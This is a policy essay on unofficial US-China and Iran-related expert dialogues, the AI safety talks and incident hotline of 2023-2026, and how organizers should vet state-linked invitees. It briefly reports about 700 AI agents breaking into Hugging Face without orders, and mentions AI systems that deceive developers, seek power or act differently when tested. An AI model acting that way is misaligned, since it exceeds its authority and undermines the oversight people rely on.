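By 2023 Ariane Tabatabai was chief of staff to an assistant secretary of defense. Soon after the articles appeared, a State Department spokesman said that she had criticized Iran in print several times and had passed a thorough background check, according to The Algemeiner's *US Lawmakers Demand Answers Over Pentagon Official’s Role in Iranian Influence Operation* (2023). Within two days of the articles, the Pentagon was investigating how she had received her security clearance, according to Semafor's *Pentagon probes official after Iran report* (2023). In a letter released by Senator Katie Britt's office, *U.S. Senators Katie Britt, Roger Wicker, Colleagues Demand Accountability*, Republican senators asked the Pentagon to suspend the clearance immediately. She kept it, according to the Washington Free Beacon's *Member of Iranian Influence Network To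 Keep Security Clearance After Pentagon Review*. The same outlet, which is hostile to her, later reported her promotion in *Biden-Harris Admin Promotes Pentagon Employee Tied to Iranian Influence Network*.

Robert Malley, the US special envoy for Iran, had worked with several of the experts. The State Department suspended his security clearance months before the emails became public and did not explain why, so the suspension is not evidence about the network.

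Vaez told The Nation that he had received death threats. He had already missed his father's funeral because his work made it unsafe for him to return to Iran. Semafor notes that the hardliners who took over in Tehran in 2021 turned on some of the same experts, whom state media accused of stirring up ethnic unrest. Vaez and Dina Esfandiary, another member, kept their jobs at the Crisis Group.

Parsi lost his position two weeks after the inquiry rejected the main charge against him. According to Iran International's *Iranian-Swedish scholar steps down after probe into his links to Tehran* (2025), the institute's director called the situation "untenable" and said he was disappointed not to have known that Parsi was running an organization that promoted closer ties with Iran. Parsi called the campaign against him political. The investigators had faulted him for not telling his university about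 the network, and for telling the institute only that his association existed. Khatibzadeh meanwhile became the Iranian foreign ministry's spokesman, an ambassador, and then head of IPIS.

### What separates the cases

All of these contacts had state links, so those links cannot explain why some look better than others. The contacts differ in four other ways.

| Case | What outsiders could know about the link | What each side got | Official channel |
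|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber talks | Specialists had written about CICIR's place in the MSS | Each side's views and worries | Suspended in 2014; the presidents made a pledge in 2015 |
| Nuclear dialogue | The hosts' ties were known | Many American explanations, mostly public already; fewer but rarer Chinese ones | None that lasted |
| Biosecurity statement | Known in the field, absent from the text | A shared text | None yet for these proposals |
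| China Reform Forum | The party link was open; the MSS role, if Joske is right, was hidden | Foreigners met Zheng; the forum gained standing | Regular official contact |
| Iran Experts Initiative | Participants knew that they were meeting the foreign ministry; readers and some employers did not | Analysts met negotiators; the ministry got drafts and publicity | Negotiations already under way |

The experts in the Iranian network had similar contacts but faced very different consequences. The Crisis Group and the European Council on Foreign Relations say openly that they talk to all parties in a conflict, and they stood by their staff. Parsi had no such organization behind him. Disclosure probably doesn't fully explain the difference, because he also faced an angry debate among Iranian exiles in Sweden, many of whom oppose any contact with the government in Tehran. But the inquiry's main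 complaints were about secrecy and one-sidedness, and he could have avoided the first with a few emails to his employers.

The source of a dialogue's funding is a less useful guide than it seems. In the Iranian case, a rule against money from hostile sources would have excluded little more than some hotel rooms, because a German foundation and the British government paid for most of what the investigators could trace. If China had applied the same rule, it would have ruled out the nuclear dialogue, since the Pentagon paid for almost all of it. Publishing sponsors' names is still useful because participants can then take them into account.

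Reciprocity is more revealing. Americans and Chinese in the nuclear dialogue could question each other, and the Chinese side included serving officers. The Iranian network had officials on only one side. Several members said they passed on what they heard to American and European governments, but neither the State Department nor the British foreign ministry would confirm this to the Swedish investigators. The emails do show drafts, travel plans and press cuttings going to Tehran.

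Unofficial talks can prepare for official ones that do not exist yet, as the nuclear dialogue was meant to do. Iran and the six powers were already negotiating by the time Khatibzadeh assembled his network, so the Swedish investigators doubted that "Track II" was the right name for it. Its members could still report what negotiators thought or argue publicly for a deal, and Tehran wanted the latter. In the cyber case, two presidents did take up the issue, but their pledge failed because it included no way to check what either government did with the data it stole.

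## AI safety dialogues since 2019: who attends and what has come of them

In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping said that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. In 2026, by the American account, Donald Trump and Xi agreed that AI should not launch major military operations on its own. That year their governments also restarted official talks on AI and agreed to set up a line for reporting incidents. Experts in unofficial talks had proposed much of this first. The proposals' influence is uncertain because both governments had other reasons to act and neither has published records of how it decided.

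### The unofficial channels

The Brookings–Tsinghua talks began in 2019, and Founders Pledge has helped fund them. They include former officials from both sides. Fu Ying leads the Tsinghua centre, and the American participants include Colin Kahl, the Pentagon's head of policy until 2023.

The delegates talk in private, but Brookings has published essays by members of both delegations on the misuse of AI by criminals and terrorists. Kyle Chan, an American, proposed that the two countries agree on what their models should refuse to do, so that attackers could not switch to the more permissive country's models. He also suggested sharing information about people who try to misuse models, and setting up "hotlines" in case a group attacks one country and makes it look like the work of the other.

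Qi Haotian, from the Chinese delegation, agreed with most of this but warned against "broad limitations on capability diffusion", which in practice means restrictions on who may have advanced AI. Beijing also opposes such restrictions, though many Chinese scholars oppose them without being told to. Another American, Michael O'Hanlon, doubted that governments could regulate AI as they regulate nuclear weapons, because computers and biology laboratories are much easier to hide. He also urged China and Taiwan to find a formula for coexistence. CSCAP had kept that subject off its agenda, but here it appeared beside essays by Chinese delegates.

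The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) are more scientific, and participants publish a joint statement after each session. The Safe AI Forum accepts no money from AI companies, according to the IDAIS website. But company staff attend, and the head of the Chinese developer Zhipu and the head of research at ByteDance signed the Beijing statement.

| Session | Main proposals | Meetings with officials |
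|---|---|---|
| Near Oxford, October 2023 | Coordinated research and rules for the most advanced AI | None reported; the British government's AI summit at Bletchley Park opened the next day |
| Beijing, March 2024 | Red lines against systems that copy or improve themselves autonomously, seek power, deceive their developers, or help with weapons of mass destruction and cyberattacks | Senior Chinese officials |
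| Venice, September 2024 | Emergency agreements between governments; research on how to check safety claims | A group of policymakers |
| Shanghai, July 2025 | Compulsory safety testing; red lines that outsiders can verify | Senior Chinese officials |
| London, April 2026 | Legal thresholds for testing and delaying dangerous models; compulsory screening of DNA orders | None reported |

After the Beijing session, the organizers wrote that officials had "expressed enthusiasm", but hosts would have done so out of politeness anyway. The organizers report two meetings with senior Chinese officials but none specifically with American ones. No session has taken place in the United States, and the two most famous scientists on the Western side, Bengio and Hinton, work in Canada. IDAIS has probably given foreign scientists more access in Beijing than it has given Chinese scientists in Washington.

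The London statement, which Tsinghua AIR published in full, suggests that Chinese participants can sign something awkward for their government. Beijing sees the country's open-weight models as a way to spread Chinese technology, yet Yao and Zhang signed a call for governments to delay the release of models with dangerous hacking skills, especially open-weight models, because nobody can recall them. Fu Ying had taken a different view in February 2025, answering Bengio's warnings about open-weight models by arguing that their openness makes problems easier to find. The London statement calls for delays only "where warranted", so Beijing could still decide that they never are. Still, a delegation under directives like those of 1958 would have had good reason to remove the passage.

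The two versions of the London statement also differ slightly. The English recommends that states "commit to prevention efforts", while the official Chinese translation recommends that they commit to working together to prevent the threats. An American official could accept the English text while rejecting any joint work with China, and a Chinese reader might not realize that.

The National Committee on U.S.-China Relations, a New York nonprofit founded in 1966, runs unofficial talks on the digital economy, where AI comes up alongside topics like data rules. These talks have the loosest connection to AI safety, and nobody has traced an official step on AI to them. The committee also gives officials a friendly audience. Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, who led the American side of the official AI talks in 2026, spoke there the week before Trump met Xi in November.

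Companies led the Western side at two private meetings in Geneva in July and October 2023. The Financial Times reported in January 2024 that staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and the Canadian developer Cohere, all builders of leading models, had met experts from Tsinghua and other state-backed Chinese institutions there. The Shaikh Group, a private mediation firm, convened the meetings, and officials in Washington, London and Beijing knew about them. Most of the Chinese participants came from institutions that advised their government, and the large Chinese AI companies did not take part. The participants published no statement, so outsiders cannot tell what either side learned.

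### China's AI Safety and Development Association

In February 2025 several of the Chinese experts from these meetings launched the China AI Safety and Development Association at a summit in Paris. They presented it as China's counterpart to the AI safety institutes that the British and American governments had announced in 2023. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) describes the association's history, drawing on dozens of interviews and several hundred Chinese documents. Guest also co-wrote the 2023 guide to AI safety dialogues, so he is not a sceptic about such contacts.

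The Association is a network of existing institutions, including Tsinghua, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and research bodies under the industry ministry. Its listed address and telephone number are at Tsinghua. In mid-2025 it had no visible staff or budget of its own, while the British institute had more than 100 employees and £50 million a year. The British and American institutes tested models for dangerous abilities. The Association mainly represented China abroad and advised the government, though some of its members also ran tests.

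Fu Ying wrote that the Association was "established with government support", but nobody has said publicly which department provided it. Singer and colleagues suggest that it may have been the National Development and Reform Commission, the country's main economic planning body. The Association's English name puts "safety" before "development", the reverse of the order in Chinese. The Association is best described as state-approved, because the government let a group of scientists and former officials speak for China on AI safety but remained free to ignore their advice.

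These scientists had worried about severe risks from AI long before their government showed much interest. Some Chinese experts raised the subject in the late 2010s. In 2021 a science ministry committee chaired by Xue Lan published principles calling for AI to remain under human control. In 2023 Chinese scientists signed an international statement comparing the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. At a Beijing conference the next year, remarks by the American physicist Max Tegmark, who had signed the first IDAIS statement, prompted several Chinese panellists to speak in favour of a Chinese institute. Groups in Beijing and Shanghai then competed for the role. Zeng Yi, of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, announced a "Chinese AI Safety Network" that June, and in September he showed the United Nations a slide with a name close to the one the Association finally took.

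Unofficial contacts clearly helped this group to form, but a government summit may have mattered more. Britain invited China to Bletchley Park in November 2023 despite criticism at home, and the British and American institutes announced there gave Chinese experts a model to copy. Singer and colleagues think the Chinese government backed the Association mainly because it wanted a part in international discussions. On that account, scientists supplied the idea and the people, and the leadership approved it for its own reasons. Zhou Peiyuan's return to Pugwash in 1985 followed a similar pattern.

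There is less evidence that the group has changed policy inside China. In April 2025 Xi led a Politburo study session on AI, and the official summary warned of "unprecedented risks and challenges". Singer and colleagues take this as a sign that the group may be influencing the leadership. The evidence is weak, because three months earlier the Chinese company DeepSeek had released a model that drew worldwide attention to Chinese AI, which could also explain the session. Seventeen Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent, have signed safety commitments, a domestic version of the promises that mostly foreign developers made at a government summit in Seoul in May 2024. A foreign idea did enter Chinese practice, but through an official summit and an industry alliance under the industry ministry. As of June 2025 China still had no binding rule requiring developers to test their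 most advanced models for catastrophic risks.

### The first official talks and the nuclear statement

Biden and Xi agreed in November 2023 to hold government talks on AI, and the two sides met in Geneva in May 2024. By then the Brookings group had been meeting for more than four years. Two of its participants, Hass and Kahl, had published an essay titled *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue* in April 2024.

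Little of this preparation was visible in Geneva. The American team consisted of technical experts led by Tarun Chhabra of the White House and Seth Center of the State Department, while China sent political and foreign policy officials. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) reports that the discussion drifted into politics and trade. The governments chose their delegations separately. Unofficial participants could have warned both that their delegations would have trouble talking to each other, but either no one did or the warnings were ignored.

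The statement on nuclear weapons came that November, when Biden and Xi met in Peru. Concordia AI, a Beijing organization that convenes safety discussions, credits the Geneva meeting for the statement in its newsletter, *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*. Unofficial talks on military AI could easily have raised the same idea, but there is no published account of it passing from such a meeting to the two presidents.

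The United States also needed no outside prompting. It had already promised in its 2022 nuclear strategy to keep a human "in the loop" in decisions to use nuclear weapons, Britain and France had made similar pledges, and in May 2024 an American official publicly asked China and Russia to do the same. MacCarthy and Schonander write that the two governments negotiated only the timing and setting of the announcement, since each had decided on the policy for its own reasons. The agreement required no concessions, and neither government can check whether the other is keeping its word. Unofficial talks may have helped Beijing see that the statement was harmless, which would be a modest contribution.

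### The restart in May 2026

The two governments did not discuss AI risks formally again for two years. Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026, and China's foreign ministry then announced that the presidents had agreed on an official AI dialogue. Bessent said the dialogue would aim to keep powerful models away from non-state actors.

Many people had already called for something similar. In January, Zhao Hai, of a state think tank in Beijing, called at Davos for the official talks to resume. In February, Fu Ying urged cooperation on catastrophic risks at the Munich Security Conference. The IDAIS statement in April was about attacks by non-state actors, as were the Brookings essays. On 12 May, Xiao Qian, deputy director of Fu Ying's centre at Tsinghua, called for narrow cooperation, including technical exchanges on testing and ways to communicate about AI incidents. The main hosts of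 the Track II talks in China were thus publicly recommending official talks just before the summit, and what the presidents agreed resembled their advice.

However, the experts and the officials may both have been reacting to the same event. On 7 April Anthropic announced that its new model, Claude Mythos, had found previously unknown weaknesses in software, and that it would not release the model to the public. MacCarthy and Schonander call this the turning point for official talks. The scientists met in London ten days after the announcement. CICIR, the institute linked to the Ministry of State Security, used Mythos as an example in an essay published on the first day of Trump's visit. If the announcement alarmed everyone, the governments might have agreed to talk without any advice from the dialogues.

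The dialogues may have made it easier for the two governments to agree on the subject. "Non-state actors" is a useful phrase for governments that suspect each other, because they can use it without accusing each other. The experts had spent months discussing the danger in those terms. But officials had used the phrase about terrorism for decades and could have arrived at it without the experts.

### The incident line

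On 20 September 2026 Bessent met He Lifeng, the Chinese vice premier in charge of economic policy, in New York. Bessent told reporters afterwards that the United States had proposed a system for the two countries to notify each other of AI incidents that could threaten national security. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) reports the proposal and the doubts about it. China's commerce ministry said the two sides had held their first AI dialogue as part of that round of trade talks, according to *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (Global Times, 2026).

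The presidents endorsed the plan during Xi's visit to Washington a few days later, and each government published its own version. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) announced a dialogue on artificial intelligence, with the next round in November, and a channel for AI incidents. The White House used Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence", and CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that it said both leaders had agreed to use it. The Chinese text did not use the term, so the two governments had no shared name for the subject. Unofficial groups spend years agreeing on such definitions.

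The hotline proposal resembles earlier proposals from the unofficial talks. Chan's essay on hotlines and Xiao's article on incident channels both came out before September, and the London statement had called for leading AI countries to share information about cyber threats. The experts' proposals came first, but that doesn't show that officials got the idea from them. Washington and Moscow have had a hotline since 1963, so officials who wanted something to announce would have thought of one quickly. They also had a new reason to propose one. In July, about 700 OpenAI agents had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face without anyone's orders, and a foreign government might mistake such an event for a deliberate attack.

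Bessent says the United States proposed the line. If the idea came from the unofficial talks, it probably reached the US Treasury through Americans, the reverse of the route that the access view usually describes. Beijing agreed to the line, and the Tsinghua scholars could have helped by making the idea familiar there, but nobody has published evidence that they did.

Sun Chenghao, also of the Tsinghua centre, told Lim and Kok that the line does not need "strategic mutual trust", only an acknowledgement that both countries are vulnerable. His argument applies the shared-interest view to an official mechanism. But the other side may not answer. When American planes bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade by mistake in 1999, US officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts. As a remedy, Sun proposes naming contact points and agreeing in advance on how to classify incidents.

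### The position in November and December 2026

On 10 November Bessent told the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations that he expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). A week later, no public statement had explained who would staff the incident line or what would happen after an alert (EconoTimes, *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*, 2026).

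Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi asked for coordination on AI safety, while Trump opposed global rules that could constrain the technology (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026). The next day Bessent said on television that the presidents had agreed that no major military operation should start without human involvement (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026).

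The Shenzhen understanding is broader than the nuclear statement of 2024, and it concerns the subject that the Brookings–Tsinghua group has discussed for seven years. In May Sun had proposed bringing more nuclear powers into the 2024 statement and adding detailed rules for assessing risk. The presidents did neither, but they extended the principle to other military decisions. By Bessent's account they added no detail, so even an officer who approves within seconds whatever target a machine selects counts as "involved". American military rules already required human judgment over the use of force, so Washington again promised roughly what it was already doing.

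Unofficial discussion returned to the official channel four days after the summit, when Brookings held a public event on the dialogue and the incident line, *What is next for the US-China AI safety dialogue?* (2026). At the start of December, the presidents were next due to meet at the G20 summit in Miami in the middle of the month. Little was still public about the line beyond the agreement to create one.

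### The case against the talks

One objection is that China uses talks about safety to press for looser controls on advanced chips, which the United States restricts to slow Chinese AI. The first official dialogue of 2026 gives this some support because it took place as part of trade negotiations. Chinese experts also often attach conditions that go beyond safety. In May, Cai Cuihong of Fudan University supported exchanges on incidents and testing, but warned against using AI security as "an all-purpose justification" for restricting open models, cloud services and scientific exchange. An American negotiator could reasonably interpret that as a complaint about export controls.

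So far the talks have not led the US to loosen its chip export controls, as critics fear. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened the controls and extended them to overseas data centres where Chinese customers rent computing power. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) lists chips and export controls among the disputes the two presidents left open. The London statement, which Chinese scientists helped to write, does not mention either subject. Some of the strongest supporters of the controls also want the talks. Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, argues for stricter limits on chips and for a safety dialogue that does not cover those limits.

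Some people in Beijing, like some in Washington, expect the other side to use safety as a pretext. McGuire wants the talks to lead to agreements that place some constraints on Chinese AI development and modest ones on American systems. MacCarthy and Schonander warn that if Washington uses the dialogue to push China away from open models, Beijing will see the safety agenda as a cover for holding back a competitor. Cai says that China would not accept being "folded passively" into rules that the United States wrote alone. Organizers can address both sides' suspicions by keeping commercial restrictions off the agenda, but they then lose the chance to discuss a measure that affects how fast each country's AI advances.

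Critics also object that China gains standing from the talks without changing its conduct. Singer and colleagues call the Association a "passport to important conversations" for the party leadership. The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, one of its members, is on the US government's list of organizations that American companies may not supply without a licence, yet its leaders have signed IDAIS statements beside famous Western scientists. By mid-2025 the Association had represented China at a summit but had not brought about safety tests of Chinese models.

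But the same international standing also gave Chinese scientists who worried about AI risk more weight at home. Singer and colleagues describe the Association's founding as a victory for a minority who had warned about catastrophic risks for years, in a country whose leaders cared mostly about growth. A boycott would have hurt that minority first. This argument is persuasive as long as the minority has some prospect of changing policy, and it weakens each year that China's developers face no serious testing requirement. Other governments benefit from such meetings too. Britain raised its profile by hosting the Bletchley Park summit, and few critics count that against the summit.

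Many US policymakers also fear that technical cooperation on safety would improve Chinese weapons or commercial models, and members of Congress have proposed laws to restrict joint AI research. The fear is reasonable for some subjects. For example, a detailed test of whether a model can help make a pathogen is partly a list of the hard steps in making one. People can also use unofficial contacts to request access to models. After the Mythos announcement, a Chinese think tank asked Anthropic for access to the model, and the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused.

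Other subjects carry less risk. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment suggests exchanging methods for testing models that behave differently when they recognize a test, and for building environments that a model cannot escape (*Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026), a report by the Chinese state newspaper China Daily on a Brookings event). These methods mostly help a developer control a model it already has. There are also quicker ways to copy American progress than attending seminars. In September three US agencies accused six Chinese companies of improving their models by training them on the outputs of American ones, a charge Beijing called groundless. If the charge is true, those companies gained know-how in a way that no rule about conferences would prevent.

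Former officials told Chow that Americans learn from these exchanges, which critics who treat every exchange as a loss also overlook. Neither side has published an account of what it gained.

### Expertise without authority, and authority without expertise

Few people in either the United States or China both understand AI well and have the authority to commit their government. At the Geneva talks in 2024, the Americans could discuss how models fail but could not change trade policy, while the Chinese delegation had diplomatic standing but few technical specialists. The 2026 talks have shifted toward officials with more authority. Bessent and He are economic officials who can reach their presidents quickly, but neither would be able to judge whether an incident report made technical sense.

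Expertise is in different places in the two countries, and in the United States it is mostly in private companies. Those companies have uneven relations with the government. In June 2026 Washington ordered Anthropic to block foreigners from two of its models, and the company withdrew one of them for everyone until the order on that model was lifted. The American academics who attend unofficial talks know the science of AI safety but do not run the leading projects. The government's AI safety institute lost its founding director soon after Trump took office.

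Most of the Chinese experts who attend the talks work at universities and state institutes. Singer and colleagues describe Chinese academics as a main route by which technical advice reaches party leaders, so they may have better access than their American counterparts. But their Association has no power over the companies that build Chinese models. Several ministries share that power, and the top leaders must decide anything that affects relations with Washington. Chan told the Brookings event that a "green light from the top in China" makes a dialogue worth having. There were rumours in the summer that Cai Qi, one of the seven men on the Politburo's Standing Committee, would lead the Chinese side, which would have given it more authority but no more expertise.

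Unofficial talks suited the similar mismatch that Evangelista found during the Cold War because arms control moved slowly enough for an idea to take eight years, but an AI incident may leave only hours to respond. In the Hugging Face attack, the first people able to see what was happening worked for private companies. No public plan for the incident line covers how a warning would get from such people to an official authorized to call Beijing. Manoj Harjani, a researcher at RSIS in Singapore, told Lim and Kok that private companies are missing from the plan.

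MacCarthy and Schonander propose that each government pair senior officials with technical experts from its own agencies. This would fix the mismatch at the government talks in Geneva, but it would leave out the company engineers who know most about the newest models. Unofficial talks could include these engineers at little political risk, as the company meetings in Geneva did in 2023. They could also rehearse the response to an incident with the people who would have to handle it. Xiao Qian has proposed such exercises, either joint or in parallel, and Qi Haotian suggests holding them within Track II talks.

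## Whom to invite, and what to find out first

Unofficial talks can bring together company engineers, ministry advisers and former officials. Organizers can exclude state-linked experts, admit only those who disclose their ties, admit them to some sessions, or seek them out for their access. The choice of policy affects honest scientists most, since anyone willing to lie about a tie can get past most of these policies.

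### Excluding state-linked experts

The case for exclusion is strongest when the subject is sensitive. In November 2024, government AI safety institutes and similar offices from several countries formed an international network without China. Its members can compare ways of testing models for dangerous abilities without worrying that a military rival will learn from the discussion. MacCarthy and Schonander regret China's absence. But every member is a government body, so the network excludes people by bloc rather than by state linkage.

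Excluding state-linked experts from an unofficial dialogue would mostly harm the scientists who cannot cut their ties. An American who objects to defence work can leave a contractor for a private university, but a Chinese AI researcher who leaves a public university will usually end up with another employer that answers to the state in some way, and may lose students and computing power by moving.

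Excluding state-linked experts puts little pressure on their government. In 1980 the US National Academy of Sciences suspended joint seminars with the Soviet Academy after Soviet authorities banished Sakharov to the city of Gorky. The suspension may have been right as a protest, but Sakharov remained in Gorky until December 1986, and the suspension cut off Soviet scientists who had no say in his treatment.

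### Admitting those who disclose their ties

A disclosure rule requires all invitees to state their employers, posts and funding. The organizers share this with the other participants, who can then discount a speaker's claims accordingly. If an invitee gives a false answer, the organizers can withdraw the invitation for a reason unrelated to nationality.

The rule works mainly on honest people. An intelligence officer with a cover job will write down the cover job, as Sergey Cherkasov would presumably have done when posing as a Brazilian student. A form that lists no state ties is therefore almost no evidence that a person has no hidden ones. The rule is still useful because it brings ordinary ties into the open and creates a record that organizers can check later.

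Disclosure can also put people at risk. Guest and colleagues suggest that organizers consider keeping the participant list from the public, or announcing only some names, because hostile publicity can deter people from coming. They do not think it is possible or desirable to hide the names from governments. Organizers can tell all participants about each other's ties and publish only the names of people who agree. People who sign a public statement should expect readers to learn their ties too, since they are asking those readers to rely on their judgment.

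### Admitting them to some sessions

An expert's tie to a defence ministry matters a great deal in a session on weaknesses in power-grid software but hardly at all in one on the meaning of "loss of control", so organizers can admit the expert to some sessions and not others. Guest and colleagues recommend a milder approach for all participants, which is to set guidelines against sharing technical specifics, choose people likely to follow them, and keep to conceptual questions, where know-how is less likely to spread.

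The main drawback of partial admission is that it harms relations between the participants. People who must leave the room know that the others are talking without them, and they may tell their governments. China's conditions for Taiwanese scholars at the CSCAP conference were a form of partial admission, and few Westerners thought them fair. Excluding people from sessions also does little to stop participants from discussing the same things at dinner.

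Admitting a guest to only some sessions is easier to defend if the decision depends on the person's work rather than their nationality. Engineers from competing American companies, for example, should not hear about each other's unpublished security flaws. An organizer can close a session to everyone who works for a competing developer or a military body, including Americans.

### Seeking them out

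Some state-linked experts are worth inviting because of their ties, since an organizer who wants to reach a government needs at least one participant its officials listen to. Velikhov could get seismologists to a secret test site, and Topchiev could take an American proposal to Khrushchev.

Organizers risk filling a meeting with well-connected people who know little about AI. In *More Voices Would Help AI Dialogue*, Xu and Sun (2024) observed that most participants in recent Track II talks on AI were foreign policy and military professionals, with few scientists or industry representatives. They argue that this narrows the discussion to geopolitics. Sun works at the Tsinghua centre that runs talks with Brookings, so this is partly an insider's criticism. Because experts with access seldom have deep technical knowledge, organizers can invite people in pairs, such as a former official and an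 engineer who already know each other.

Officials also retire, change jobs and fall from favour, so organizers who choose people for their connections need to update the invite list regularly. Guest and colleagues see a trade-off, because high turnover creates more relationships but repeated meetings create stronger ones. They also recommend inviting people with differing views of the other countries. A known critic of China who comes home from a meeting and says that one proposal is sensible will probably carry more weight in Washington than someone who has always favoured cooperation.

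### What to find out about an invitee

Organizers need to know five things about an invitee before they can apply any of these policies. The first is which body oversees the invitee's employer, since the employer's name means little without it. That body may be a ministry, an army or an intelligence service. The second is which party or military posts the invitee holds, because these show whom they must obey besides their employer. The third is who funds them, which shows what subjects could be awkward. The fourth is who approved the trip, because that person or office may have attached conditions to it. The fifth is who at home will read the report afterwards, because the invitee will mainly be speaking to those readers.

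| Question | Invitee from China, Russia or Iran | Invitee from the United States or an allied country |
|---|---|---|
| Employer and parent body | The institution's website in its own language, which often names the supervising ministry; specialist studies of intelligence links | Company filings; public records of government contracts |
| Party, military or advisory posts | The full biography on that website; notices of appointment | Biographies; membership lists of government advisory boards |
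| Funding | Grants that the invitee's papers acknowledge | The same; universities' reports of foreign money; registers of foreign agents |
| Who approved the trip | Ask the invitee | Ask the invitee |
| Who will read the report | Ask the invitee | Ask the invitee |

Records on Western invitees have gaps too. US universities must report any foreign source that gives them more than $250,000 in a year through gifts or contracts. Quinn (2026), in *The Legal Battle to Reveal Universities’ Foreign Funders*, explains that the law requires them to report only the country of a non-government source. The first Trump administration began requiring names and addresses about six years ago, and the Education Department told universities for years that it would not release them. It has since reversed that position, and the matter is in court. An organizer who looks up an American professor's university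 may therefore find a large sum listed by country, with no source named and no indication whether any of it reached that professor.

Organizers can't answer the last two questions from public sources, and the easiest way to ask them fairly is to include everyone, starting with the hosts. Many Chinese academics need their employer's approval to travel abroad, and Americans with security clearances have to report foreign trips to a security officer. Staff of AI companies often need permission to speak. If the organizers begin by saying which officials they will brief, a Chinese guest is less likely to take the question as an accusation.

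It is not worth asking participants whether they have directives to avoid a subject, because those who do will probably also have directives not to admit it. They are about as likely to say no as people without directives, so asking only forces some people to lie. It is better to assume that directives may exist and to ask things people can answer truthfully, such as who normally receives their trip reports.

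When a background check flags a candidate, organizers should ask questions before deciding whether to invite them, because most flagged candidates may have no hidden ties. Suppose four of 200 candidates have a hidden tie to an intelligence service. A check that catches three of them but also flags a tenth of the other 196, because of a shared name or an old joint paper, will flag about 23 people, of whom only three (13%) have the tie. Rejecting everyone flagged would turn away about 20 people with no such tie and still admit one who has it.

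### Disclosed and hidden ties

A disclosed state tie should affect how much weight listeners give a person's words, but seldom whether the person may come. A hidden tie should count against the person, because listeners can't discount what they hear for a tie they don't know about.

The most useful recent case is that of Sue Mi Terry, an American former CIA analyst and White House official who was a Korea expert at the Council on Foreign Relations, a New York think tank. In July 2024 federal prosecutors charged her with acting as an unregistered agent of South Korea, an American ally. In *Former Government Official Arrested for Acting as Unregistered Agent*, the U.S. Department of Justice alleged that she provided access, information and advocacy in exchange for luxury goods and funding. On 13 October 2026, weeks before the trial, the department agreed, without explaining why, to suspend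 the case and drop it after 12 months if she keeps to certain conditions.

Terry admitted no wrongdoing but agreed to a statement of facts. *US halts prosecution of former CIA analyst* (ABC News, 2026), an Associated Press story, reports that she gave a South Korean intelligence officer notes from an off-the-record meeting with Antony Blinken, then secretary of state. *US to drop S. Korea intelligence case against ex-CIA analyst* (Reuters, 2026) describes them as notes she had prepared for the meeting, which would be a lesser breach. She also accepted designer goods worth more than $9,200, 19 restaurant meals and $37,000 for a policy programme she ran. Her lawyer says she was an independent scholar and a harsh critic of the South Korean government.

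That defence may be true, but she could still have told her colleagues about the money. She would have passed a background check that looked only for Chinese, Russian or Iranian connections. If she had disclosed the payments, other experts could have decided what to say in front of her.

Experts who don't mention a state tie aren't always hiding it. A researcher at CICIR will write "CICIR" on the form and leave out the Ministry of State Security. She may not be free to say more, but anyone can look up the connection, so the organizers can add it themselves. The members of the Iran Experts Initiative are a harder case, since they could safely have told their employers about the network and some did not. Other people do not know about the tie, as may have been true of some staff at the China Reform Forum.

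A reasonable test is whether the invitee avoided giving false or misleading answers to questions that he or she could safely have answered truthfully. A scientist who leaves out an interrogation by the security police passes, but a think-tank fellow who takes money from an intelligence service and writes "none" under funding fails, whichever country the money came from.

### Sanctions and export controls

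American law has separate rules for people whom Americans may not deal with and organizations that Americans may not supply. The Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control keeps a list of "Specially Designated Nationals" (SDNs), people and organizations whose assets the United States has frozen. Americans may not provide services to them without a licence, and a flight, a hotel room or an interpreter can count as a service. An American organizer may therefore need a licence before inviting someone on this list.

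The US Commerce Department added the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a host of the 2024 Beijing dialogue, to its Entity List, effective 25 March 2025. The list restricts exports to the organizations on it. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Additions to the Entity List* (2025) gives the reason as acquiring and trying to acquire American items "in support of China's military modernization". It refers to large AI models and advanced chips for defence purposes, but it covers the academy and one company together and does not specify which of them did what. The listing applies to every item under US export rules, and the department will refuse licences by default.

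*Beijing AI academy slams inclusion on US Entity List* (Cheng, 2025), published in the state newspaper China Daily, reports the academy's reply that its research was public and that it had taken part in international dialogues on AI safety. Neither rules out military work. Critics of cross-bloc talks can fairly cite this reply as an example of an institution using its participation as a defence.

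The listing does not forbid Americans to talk to the academy's scientists, but "items" include unpublished technical know-how, which a conversation can transfer. The rules generally don't cover published information, including what speakers present at conferences open to the interested public. A closed dialogue under the Chatham House Rule is not open in this way, so a technical remark that would be lawful at a public conference may need a licence there. The simplest precaution is for speakers to publish their test methods or slides before the meeting and keep to them. Model demonstrations need separate care. In July 2026, for example, the US government was still restricting Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 to approved American users, according to MacCarthy and Schonander.

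Ownership can matter as well. In September 2025 the department extended its restrictions to foreign companies at least half owned by parties on its lists, as Skadden's *BIS Suspends Affiliates Rule for One Year* (2025) explains. The department suspended this rule in November 2025 under a trade deal with China, and the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) prolonged the suspension to 10 January 2027. Anyone planning a meeting for spring 2027 should therefore find out who owns an invitee's company, and check again shortly before the event.

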